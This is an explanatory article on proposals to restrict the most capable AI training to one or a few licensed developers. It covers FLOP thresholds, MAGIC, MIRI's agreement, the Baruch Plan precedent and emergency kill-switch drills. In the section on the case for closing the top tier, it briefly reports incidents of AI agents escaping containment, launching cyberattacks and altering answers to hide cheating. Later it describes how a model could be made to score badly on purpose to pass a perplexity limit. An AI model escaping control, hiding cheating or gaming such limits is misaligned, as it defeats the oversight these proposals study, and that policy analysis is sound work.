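# Licensing the most capable AI to one or a few developers

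## What it means to license the most capable AI

Licensing the most capable AI to one or a few developers is a proposed form of regulation that would ban the most advanced AI work for everyone except named or approved organisations, which would have to meet strict safety, security and inspection conditions. Researchers and campaigners have published most of the detailed proposals since 2023. Some would license a few companies, while others would give the work to one international body, as *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for systems that outdo people at most kinds of work. Nobody has run such a scheme, so the literature consists mainly of designs and arguments, with precedents from fields such as nuclear energy.

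Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. General-purpose systems can write, program and answer scientific questions, unlike narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A frontier model becomes an ordinary one when stronger models appear, so a law on frontier AI covers different systems over time.

### Training runs and FLOP

Developers make these systems by training them. A model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Computers run enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjust the parameters slightly at each step to improve its predictions. This whole process is called a training run.

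The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10²⁵, which is a one followed by 25 zeros. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than 300 years to perform 10²⁵. Ten thousand such chips running constantly would need about twelve days.

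Most proposals for international rules use this number to decide which models to regulate, according to Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of proposals published since 2023. The reasoning is that models that take more computation to train tend to be more capable, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, and that more capable models can do more harm. But the "laws" are observed regularities, and a model's FLOP total shows only that it may deserve a closer look. Researchers also disagree about what to count. Some would include only the main training run, while others would add the computation used to refine the model afterwards and run it for users. The review lists other possible criteria, such as the number of parameters, the quality of the training data and the capabilities developers expect, but most of them would be harder for regulators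 to measure.

### Why governments can control computing power

Governance proposals repeatedly focus on chips, although AI systems also need data and algorithms. Sastry and colleagues (2024) give the standard explanation in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Large training runs are detectable because they often need thousands of specialised chips in a big data centre that uses a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable because a government can withhold a physical object far more easily than a data set, a method or a finished model, which people can copy. Computing power is quantifiable, so an inspector can check a reported figure. Finally, a handful of firms dominate key steps in chip production, such as design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography that prints the finest circuits, so governments have few places to watch. Together, these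 properties let a state see who is building advanced AI and influence who gets to build it.

Hausenloy and colleagues describe how that influence could work. Most AI companies train on computers that belong to cloud providers, which already track the size of training runs for their own business purposes. Countries that joined the agreement would require the providers to block any run above a set size. Over the longer term, these countries would also keep a directory of advanced chips and restrict exports to countries that stayed outside. The plan depended on few actors being able to gather enough chips to train a leading model. In 2023 the researcher Lennart Heim put the number at under a hundred, and probably about thirty. The export restrictions have a precedent in the controls that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have used to keep certain AI chips and chip-making equipment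 from China.

Control over chips weakens as training gets cheaper. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million in computing today would cost about $1 million in four years, and many more organisations could afford it. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say the authorities would have to keep lowering the threshold. That would keep dangerous models above it for a while, but it would also cover more and more developers who pose little danger.

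### The three tiers

Schemes of this kind usually sort AI development into three tiers. The lowest is unrestricted and covers nearly all AI work, including narrow systems and small general ones. Anyone may work in the middle tier, subject to duties such as reporting, audits and tests for dangerous capabilities. The schemes differ most in how they treat the top tier.

Governments can leave the most capable AI open to all developers under the same oversight. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty close to this, in which one computing threshold triggers rigorous audits and a network of public AI safety institutes can pause a project whose risks are unacceptable. Governments can also license the most capable AI to one or a few developers. Under the MAGIC plan, oversight is mandatory above a lower "Frontier Threshold", and only the consortium may train models above a higher "Horizon Threshold".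 A third option is to prohibit such AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's bill before the US Congress, would let nobody develop or deploy AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks.

A scheme can combine these treatments. Some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set a further limit above the licensed work, beyond which even the international laboratory would have to stop. Under one proposal, this prohibition would last until adequate means of safety and control exist.

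A licence is a legally required permission that an authority grants on conditions and can take away. Most licences, such as driving licences, are open to anyone who qualifies. An exclusive scheme instead allows only named or licensed developers to do top-tier work. The result is a monopoly if there is one licence holder and an oligopoly if there are a few. Both terms describe who may develop the systems, who may not be the same people who may use or sell them. The MAGIC consortium, for example, would hold a monopoly on development but share the benefits among its member states. A moratorium is a ban that is meant to last until stated conditions are met or a period ends. The MAGIC plan combines a monopoly and a moratorium in a single rule, which permits the consortium to do the work and forbids it to every other laboratory in the world.

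### Reasons for and against closing the top tier

The case for closing the tier begins with loss of control, meaning a system that acts against its developers' wishes and that people cannot stop or correct. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that inspecting finished models comes too late, because developers do not understand the inner workings of current models and a system may gain dangerous abilities during training, so someone must be able to stop the training run. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, made a similar case to the Security Council in September 2026. *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he pointed to incidents that summer in which AI agents escaped their containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered answers to hide cheating. The incidents are documented, but it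 is an inference that they foreshadow an irreversible catastrophe, and experts disagree about how likely one is. Even systems that obey could be misused, for example by terrorists. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that AI could already reinvent dangerous chemicals, and that one country's rules do little against harm that starts in another. Bengio also listed the concentration of power as a danger, since a small group in a handful of countries now makes decisions that affect everyone. Competition makes all these dangers worse, because a company that slows down to be careful loses ground to one that does not, and governments hear the same argument about rival nations. An exclusive scheme would remove most of the competitors.

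Opponents first object that the world would lose the benefits of more capable AI. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Daniel Castro, president of ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank for technology policy, replied that such AI could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Castro was objecting to a ban, and his argument is weaker against a scheme whose licence holder can still do the research and share it. But a single laboratory may work slowly, and Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress, including on safety. Another objection is that a licence few can hold protects its holders from newcomers and, if they are companies, lets them charge higher prices. The holders also become the regulator's main source of expertise, so a scheme meant to prevent a dangerous concentration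 of power would create one by law. Others doubt that the evidence of danger is good enough to justify so drastic a step. The science of testing for dangerous capabilities is still immature, and the researcher Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, observes that a model able to answer questions about biology cannot necessarily help a novice to build a weapon.

Much of this dispute is about who has the burden of proof. If regulators must show that a model is dangerous before they stop it, weak tests are a reason to keep the tier open. Some writers would instead require developers to show that a model is safe, which makes weak tests a reason to close the tier.

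### The position in December 2026

No country or international body appears to run an exclusive licence for frontier AI as of early December 2026. The United States, where many of the leading developers are based, has only voluntary arrangements at the federal level. An executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a framework in which developers may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. That part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. These pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026,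 *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). California, New York and Illinois do have binding laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as resting on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These are middle-tier duties in the terms above.

The US government has nonetheless shown that it can cut off access to a particular model. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that in June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds. It lifted the restrictions about three weeks later. It also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. These measures restricted who could use finished models but did not stop any company from training new ones.

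Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission explains, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to be among the most advanced and so to carry systemic risk. Its provider must notify the EU's AI Office and meet further obligations, and EUbusiness reported that the Commission's enforcement powers would begin on 2 August 2026. Any number of companies may train models above the 10²⁵ threshold. China requires providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion to file with the authorities, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such rules, reports that 796 services had completed the filing by 28 February 2026. The filing requirement is therefore not exclusive, and it applies to public services, whereas a top-tier licence would apply to training.

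International bodies have done less. In 2023, Ho and colleagues listed licensing and chip controls among the functions an international body could perform, and found little existing oversight or certification. Two years later, Scholefield and colleagues still described many existing initiatives as voluntary or broadly worded.

### Licence or ban

The Sanders and Casar bill, which has not become law, has "ban" in its title but would also introduce something like a licence. It would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set clear rules and procedures for reviewing models. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reads this as effectively a permit system, because the new department would decide what counts as "advanced" and grant laboratories the credentials to work on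 it.

Laws with different names can also impose the same rule. In an invented example, one country's Frontier AI Prohibition Act forbids anyone to train a model above some number of FLOP, except a developer that has proved to the safety agency that people will always be able to shut the model down. A neighbouring country's Frontier AI Licensing Act lets any developer train above the same threshold once it has a licence, and the agency there grants a licence to each developer that has given the same proof. Both laws impose the same penalties.

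If only one developer in each country can supply the proof, only that developer can train above the line, and the "prohibition" has produced a monopoly. If no developer can supply it, no one trains above the line in either country. The Licensing Act is then a de facto ban, since it allows training on paper but no one can get permission. Its supporters may have voted for it because they opposed a ban. To know what they were voting for, they would have needed to ask whether any developer could pass the test and what a developer that passed would then be free to do.

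## Where the top tier begins

An exclusive licensing scheme must first define where the top tier starts, because licence conditions bind only the developers above that line. A low threshold would bar universities and small companies from work they do now, while a high one may leave anyone free to build dangerous systems. One advantage of setting the threshold in floating-point operations (FLOP) is that developers can calculate the size of a training run before starting it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, would ideally limit capabilities directly. But they argue that nobody knows a model's capabilities until it exists, and by then it may be impossible to contain.

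### The proposed lines

Hausenloy and colleagues proposed MAGIC in October 2023 without giving a figure for its Frontier Threshold. They suggested banning training above 10²⁴ FLOP outside the consortium, with the leading models of the time in mind. A month later, one of them published a full treaty text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). It has a Danger Threshold, above which developers must show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits, and a Moratorium Threshold, above which states prohibit the systems.

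*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published by MIRI's researchers in November 2025, proposes a prohibition with no licence holder at first, but its thresholds are the most fully argued. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), would allow far larger training runs and would also limit how fast a finished system may compute, in FLOP per second.

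| Proposal | Lower line | Top line |
|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues, October 2023 | Frontier Threshold, no figure: oversight | Horizon Threshold, 10²⁴ FLOP suggested: closed to all but MAGIC |
| Miotti, November 2023 | Danger Threshold, 10²¹ FLOP: regulation | Moratorium Threshold, 10²⁴ FLOP: prohibition |
| MIRI, November 2025 | Monitored Threshold, 10²² FLOP: monitoring | Strict Threshold, 10²⁴ FLOP: prohibition of new training |
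| Aguirre, 2025 | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second: reporting | 10²⁷ FLOP or 10²⁰ FLOP per second: prohibition until an international agreement lifts the cap |

Every threshold set at 10²⁴ FLOP would have covered models that were already on the market. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and outside estimates put its training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the limit in the two 2023 proposals. MIRI's researchers name two smaller models that also exceed their Strict Threshold: DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴. Anyone can download either of them. The lower thresholds would also cover GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. It would need safeguards under Miotti's treaty and monitoring under MIRI's agreement. Aguirre's cap is the only one in the table that GPT-4 would not exceed, though its developer would have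 to report the model.

The proposals also differ in what happens to a model above the line. Miotti's treaty would prohibit the "possession and use" of such systems as well as their development, so on a literal reading OpenAI would have had to withdraw GPT-4. MIRI's agreement covers new training and would let people keep using existing models.

MIRI's researchers accept that their line of 10²⁴ FLOP is low, since they do not think current frontier models are dangerous in the relevant sense. Nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher, and they compare this to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. They add that companies have begun to admit they cannot rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. The agreement would also take a year or two to come into effect, and by then a 10²⁴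 run would produce a better model than it does now. These are reasons for caution, but not for choosing 10²⁴ over 10²³ or 10²⁵, and the researchers say they are not tied to the figure.

A line that cautious would affect many developers. MIRI estimates that a 10²⁴ run costs around a million dollars, which a great many companies and universities could afford. A commenter on MIRI's explanation pointed out that the EU's line for systemic risk is ten times higher, at 10²⁵, and that California's definition of a frontier model starts at 10²⁶. Those laws impose duties on developers of models above the line but don't limit who can build them, so a line set too low means some extra paperwork. Under an exclusive scheme, the same mistake would bar developers without a license from building those models at all.

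MIRI's agreement backs up its FLOP limits with a limit on hardware. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take 730 days to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴ FLOP, long enough that somebody might notice, but only about a week to reach the Monitored Threshold, which is a hundred times lower. The hardware rule therefore helps enforce the prohibition much more than the monitoring. MIRI's researchers also doubt that inspectors could reliably find clusters of 16 chips.

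### How fast the line erodes

A FLOP threshold stays fixed while the models that can be trained below it improve. Suppose a law restricts training above 10²⁶ FLOP because regulators think models of that size are dangerous. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a developer can train an equally capable model with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two, which is one thirty-sixth of the threshold. Anyone could then legally train the kind of model the law was meant to restrict.

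The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They took 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and fitted a single scale of capability to all of them. On that scale a model's capability C depends on its training computation F as

C = k ln F + b

where k is the gain from more computation and b is the quality of the algorithms. To separate the two, the researchers looked at three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Within each generation Meta had used the same methods at several sizes, so the differences in capability came from computation. This gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

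The estimate is rough. The two older LLaMA generations imply a four- or fivefold gain each year and the newest implies twentyfold, while the overall range is one to fifty. Counting only the models with the best algorithms raised the central estimate to ninefold. The rate determines how long a regulator's compute threshold would stay useful. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years at threefold a year, the older estimate on which MIRI's agreement relies, in about two and a half years at sixfold, and in just over one year at fiftyfold. At onefold, the bottom of the range, there would be no gain and the capability would still take 10²⁶ FLOP.

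A developer's own figures suggest that the problem already exists. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer stated on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. These models would fall below the 10²⁶ threshold California chose for its frontier models, and well below Aguirre's cap. The statement gives no totals for individual models, so it cannot confirm any particular rate of erosion.

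According to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), an Anthropic employee clarified that the disclosed totals include the training done after the main run. The poster thought this was bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, because dangerous models might soon need only small ones. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities need. Nesov also noted that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to be above 10²⁶, and guessed that its next very large run might take about 1.5 × 10²⁷, which would cross even Aguirre's line.

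MIRI proposes to counter this erosion by slowing algorithmic progress as well. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, its researchers reason, the chip clusters that inspectors must watch shrink to a third of their size each year, until ordinary home computers become dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold by itself. The agreement would therefore restrict research that makes general AI more capable, and inspectors would allow only approved methods in training runs between its two thresholds. The researchers think this is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. They also call the restriction regrettable, and it would cover research that uses hardly any computing power.

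The licence holder's own discoveries can also make the threshold less effective. Hausenloy and colleagues expected MAGIC to look for ways to get the same capability from smaller models. If those methods got out, others could apply them to the largest models available to make much stronger ones. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore wanted MAGIC to vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

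### What a FLOP count misses

Even a correct total can understate what a model can do. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model picks up much of the larger one's ability for a fraction of the computation. Aguirre's *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* propose counting every computation that could have affected the final model, including the training of any model that supplied its data. A model that took 10²³ FLOP of its own but learned from the outputs of a 10²⁶ model would count as slightly more than 10²⁶. Training attempts that people looked at and threw away would not count. The rule covers distillation in principle, but a regulator would need to know where the training data came from, and a company that distils a rival's model through its public service may not know the rival's total.

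Reinforcement learning also makes it hard to define the top tier by training compute. After pretraining, the main run in which a model learns to predict text, developers train it further by rewarding good answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. They did about equally well at predicting text but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly the same pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140. A rule that counted only pretraining compute would miss these gains. A rule that counted both stages would treat a FLOP of either kind as equally valuable, and there is little reason to think they are.

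Models such as OpenAI's o1 also improve their answers by computing for longer when used. This doesn't add to the training total, so Aguirre adds the cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, equal to 100,000 chips each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. MIRI's agreement mainly restricts training. MIRI concedes that if a model existed that could do catastrophic harm when run, governments would also have to control its use, with more intrusive measures.

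The unit also needs a definition. Miotti's treaty defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, which is fairly precise, while MIRI's cost estimates assume 8-bit operations, which are cheaper and run much faster on newer chips. Without a rule for converting between the two, a developer could argue that low-precision arithmetic does not count.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) conclude that the link between pretraining computation and capability has weakened, and that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified old one. They still consider computation the best available proxy before a model is in use, but recommend that regulators use it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to track a fixed level of capability. That suits the EU's law, which puts extra duties on whichever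 models are the most advanced. It suits an exclusive scheme less well, because there will always be a top 20, whether or not those models are dangerous. A scheme that closes the tier to other developers needs a reason to think that the systems above the line are hazardous in themselves.

### Measuring capability instead

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that lies between computation and capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested that developers compare their models by pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The text is divided into short pieces called tokens. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, the loss over N tokens is

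L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

and a lower figure is better. Perplexity is another expression of the same quantity, e raised to the power L. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on this measure, and not to cross each one until they have reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

Loss captures improvements in pretraining algorithms that a FLOP count misses, and these improvements seem to have been large recently. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined loss figures for 13 OpenAI models, measured on code from the company's own files. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Other indicators of capability did not speed up as much, and researchers disagree about why.

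The measure has its own weaknesses. Loss depends on how a developer splits text into tokens, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. A developer could also make a capable model score badly on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives the letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite and it passes any limit. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also think existing pretrained models may be good enough that reinforcement learning alone could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which would make the limit largely irrelevant.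 They still support the idea, provided a reasonable third party acts as referee, because it would slow development and later agreements could build on it.

A capability line would instead define the top tier by what a system can do. Miotti's treaty has one alongside its FLOP limits. States would prohibit AI that reaches human level at a wide variety of intellectual tasks, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Aguirre sorts systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence (expert-level performance). A system strong in one, such as AlphaFold or GPT-4, needs no permission for training. A system strong in two must be registered before training, and a system strong in all three needs a national authority to approve its safety plan in advance. These properties determine how strictly a system is regulated, but the outright prohibition in Aguirre's scheme still depends on FLOP.

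Such definitions are hard to apply because capability is hard to measure. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that, unlike a thermometer, no existing scale of AI capability has units of constant size, and that every available measure captures something related to capability but different from it. Ho, Denain and colleagues, who built one of the more careful scales, say it is unclear what a score of 3 means. A single score also hides differences between models. Claude models, for example, did better than their overall scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images. The ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 units of one another, at a time when the frontier was moving by 0.55 units a year. A legal threshold at any particular score could therefore admit one developer and exclude its rival because of the choice of tests.

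The difficulty remains even with inside access. The evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, an ability that many people would want a top-tier line to cover. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A regulator with the power to see everything would face the same ambiguity, and outsiders could not check its decision.

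Some proposals avoid judging models. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit the computing power a company spends on making AI more capable. Their definition deliberately errs towards counting too much, because companies would relabel their work to escape a narrower one. Anthropic proposes combining several tests, including what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring and how much of the development work AI does, with independent evaluators inside the laboratories. This would probably give the fullest picture available, but it is also the hardest approach to write into a criminal law, which has to tell developers in advance what is forbidden.

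### Who may move the line

Whatever measure a threshold uses, someone will have to update it. The EU's AI Act already requires the European Commission to update its thresholds as technology develops, and Erben and colleagues recommend regular reviews with expert advice. Under Miotti's treaty, member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, and a new international agency would be responsible for adjusting them. But the treaty only obliges states to negotiate in good faith to create the agency, so for some time the conference might review thresholds that nobody has the power to change. A yearly meeting is also slow. At the sixfold rate, a threshold that was right at one conference would be six times too high by the next.

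Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if that was safe. He suggests provable guarantees as the standard for safety. The agency in Miotti's treaty may lift the moratorium once it has compelling evidence that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. The same agency would also do research on very powerful systems, so it would be judging its own work when it decided how much of the field stays closed to everyone else. A simple change to the draft would give the research and the decision to separate bodies.

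Lowering the threshold can ban models that already exist. Better algorithms make a new 10²³ FLOP run more dangerous than an old one, but they do not change existing models. If the parties to Miotti's treaty cut the Moratorium Threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, its ban on possession would cover GPT-3, a model from 2020. A rule like MIRI's, which applies only to new training, lets regulators lower the threshold without recalling older models.

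## One international developer

The idea of giving the most dangerous work to a single international body dates from 1946. That January, the US Secretary of State asked a committee led by his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity and development agency, led the committee's advisers, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The State Department published their work, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, in March.

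The panel did not think inspection alone was enough, because the same mines, enrichment plants and reactors can supply a power station or a bomb. An inspector who found a reactor would still have to guess its owners' intentions. The panel proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant able to make bomb material in quantity, and do the research on atomic explosives itself. Countries could do safer work under licence, such as using radioactive isotopes in hospitals and running small research reactors. A country that built its own enrichment plant would then break the agreement, whatever purpose it gave.

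The case for a single AI developer rests on the same logic. If only one organisation may train models above the threshold, an inspector who finds a training run that large anywhere else does not have to judge whether the model is safe. Scholars who have revisited the idea for AI think a monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than a system of inspected national programmes, though states might lose some sovereignty. No one has tested this in either field.

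The panel also wanted the Authority's plants spread across several countries, so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing the ones on its own territory, and any seizure would warn the rest. Its distinction between safe and dangerous work was less sound, because it overestimated how well engineers could "denature" nuclear fuel by mixing in isotopes that would spoil it for bombs.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. The Baruch Plan kept the Authority but added guaranteed punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states outlaw and destroy the weapons before any system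 of control existed. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet consent the plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Under Baruch's timetable, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to an international authority and given up its own project while the United States still held the only bombs. Soviet leaders expected the authority to have a pro-American majority, and without the veto they could not have blocked its punishments. Some historians blame the plan's failure on Baruch's additions, which Acheson and Lilienthal both disliked. Others think that Stalin, who had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, would have refused any version. The episode therefore doesn't show that a monopoly is impossible, but it does show how hard it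 is to agree on one when a single country is ahead and nobody trusts the order of the steps.

### How MAGIC would work

MAGIC's member states would forbid outside training above the Horizon Threshold from the start, using the cloud providers and chip controls described earlier, and would verify one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues point to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, as projects that already keep a technology in one place. The comparison is weak because no law forbids a rival to CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which few could afford to copy. MAGIC would have to rely on a prohibition rather than on expense to prevent rivals, and keep that prohibition in force as training got cheaper.

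The consortium would then return to existing models, which in 2023 meant systems at about the level of GPT-4. Its researchers would try to reach the same abilities with more interpretable designs whose limits were known, instead of training a larger model. One candidate was Cognitive Emulation, which is meant to make a system's abilities predictable by having it imitate human reasoning. Another, the Open Agency model, separates a system's picture of the world from the parts that plan and act. The proposal leaves open how the consortium would get the existing models from the companies that own them.

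The consortium would move on to more capable systems only after building one that was both provably safe and as capable as existing models, and it would do so slowly. If it could not prove safety, it would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. If the proof never came, nobody would be developing the most capable AI. Hausenloy and colleagues do not say what would count as proof or who outside the consortium would check it.

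They do explain why this approach needs a monopoly. Safer designs carry what they call a "safety tax", because a system without the safeguards will usually be more capable and easier to sell. With no competitors above the line, the consortium could accept this disadvantage. But they concede that there was little empirical evidence for the safer designs, so the plan would exclude all other developers above the line based on a theoretical possibility.

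Security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons site. The computers would use specialised hardware and have no connection to the internet. Scientists would pass strict background checks, undergo continuing "lifestyle monitoring", and each know only part of the project. They would sign non-disclosure agreements, which they could be imprisoned for breaking, and clauses barring them from similar AI projects after they left. The site would be in a neutral country. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore for its technical expertise, stability and good relations with both the United States and China.

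They cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that such secrecy can work. The wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs employed 130,000 people at its peak without the American public finding out. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the bomb's design at Los Alamos, passed the details to the Soviet government, whose first bomb was close to a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Strict compartments and background checks failed to stop the kind of leak that mattered most to the project's purpose. A stolen AI model would be worse in one respect, since a thief could run a copy without building a factory first.

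Any country could join the moratorium, which would work better the more countries joined, but only a selected group of scientists would do the advanced research. They would be chosen based on expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and international balance. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge a conflict between inclusion and security, and present this arrangement as a way to ease it. A government whose nationals failed the checks would have to rely on the consortium's own account of its work.

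In return, members would share the benefits. The consortium would begin with narrow systems for particular scientific problems, such as extending AlphaFold or looking for a cure for cancer, and would give the results to all members after checking that they posed no danger. Copying a scientific result costs almost nothing, so sharing it should be easy. General-purpose systems would come later, if they were safe enough, and dividing their large economic gains would be harder. The early benefits are a weak incentive to join, because MAGIC would leave narrow AI unrestricted everywhere, and a company or university outside the consortium could make the same medical discoveries. Only the general-purpose systems would give members something they couldn't get elsewhere, and those might take decades to arrive or never arrive.

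Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether the proposal is politically feasible and what legislation it would need. They only sketch how it might begin. The United States and a few other countries with oversight of most advanced AI development would each impose a national moratorium, and a treaty would join these together.

Their closing precedents don't fill that gap. One of them, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, is a good example of countries agreeing to phase out a profitable technology, in this case chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. But industry had substitutes in sight for most uses of those chemicals, and the protocol gave nobody the sole right to keep developing the dangerous ones. The Baruch Plan is the closer precedent for that, but it failed.

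### The later versions

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) gives the consortium more to do. Miotti wrote it for the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023, though the current version has a later date. MAGIC is still the only body allowed to work above the top line, but it also sets and updates that line, certifies the national regulators who oversee the middle tier, and maintains an emergency system that Miotti calls a kill switch.

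The switch has three stages: detection, in which officials watch for signs of danger; alarm; and response, in which regulators halt a training run or withdraw a model from users. It would rely mostly on quick communication with developers and the companies that supply their computers, so regulators would practise every few months to find out how long a halt took. Miotti gives the example of a government and OpenAI together withdrawing ChatGPT for a few minutes as an exercise.

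The drills are one of the more practical ideas in these proposals, because they would measure how long it takes to stop a dangerous run. If it takes a week, neither MAGIC nor an ordinary licensing law can stop the run in time. But a reader of one of Miotti's later plans raised a problem that drills would not reveal. Shutting down is costly for a developer or a data centre, so the company might hesitate in a real emergency. The reader suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly.

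Miotti also set out a timetable. One major country would adopt a limit on training and build its emergency system, the first summit's participants would see a treaty six months later, and most of the major AI powers would sign it within a year, by November 2024. No country has yet adopted such a limit, and the treaty remains a draft.

*A Narrow Path*, a longer plan that Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024) announced that October, puts the steps in a different order. Phase 0 consists of national laws and institutions that would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The laws would prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems and systems able to escape the environment they run in. Developers would need a licence to train a model above a certain size. Phase 1 would add international institutions to keep rivalry between states from undoing these measures. Phase 2 covers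 the science needed to build transformative AI that stays under human control.

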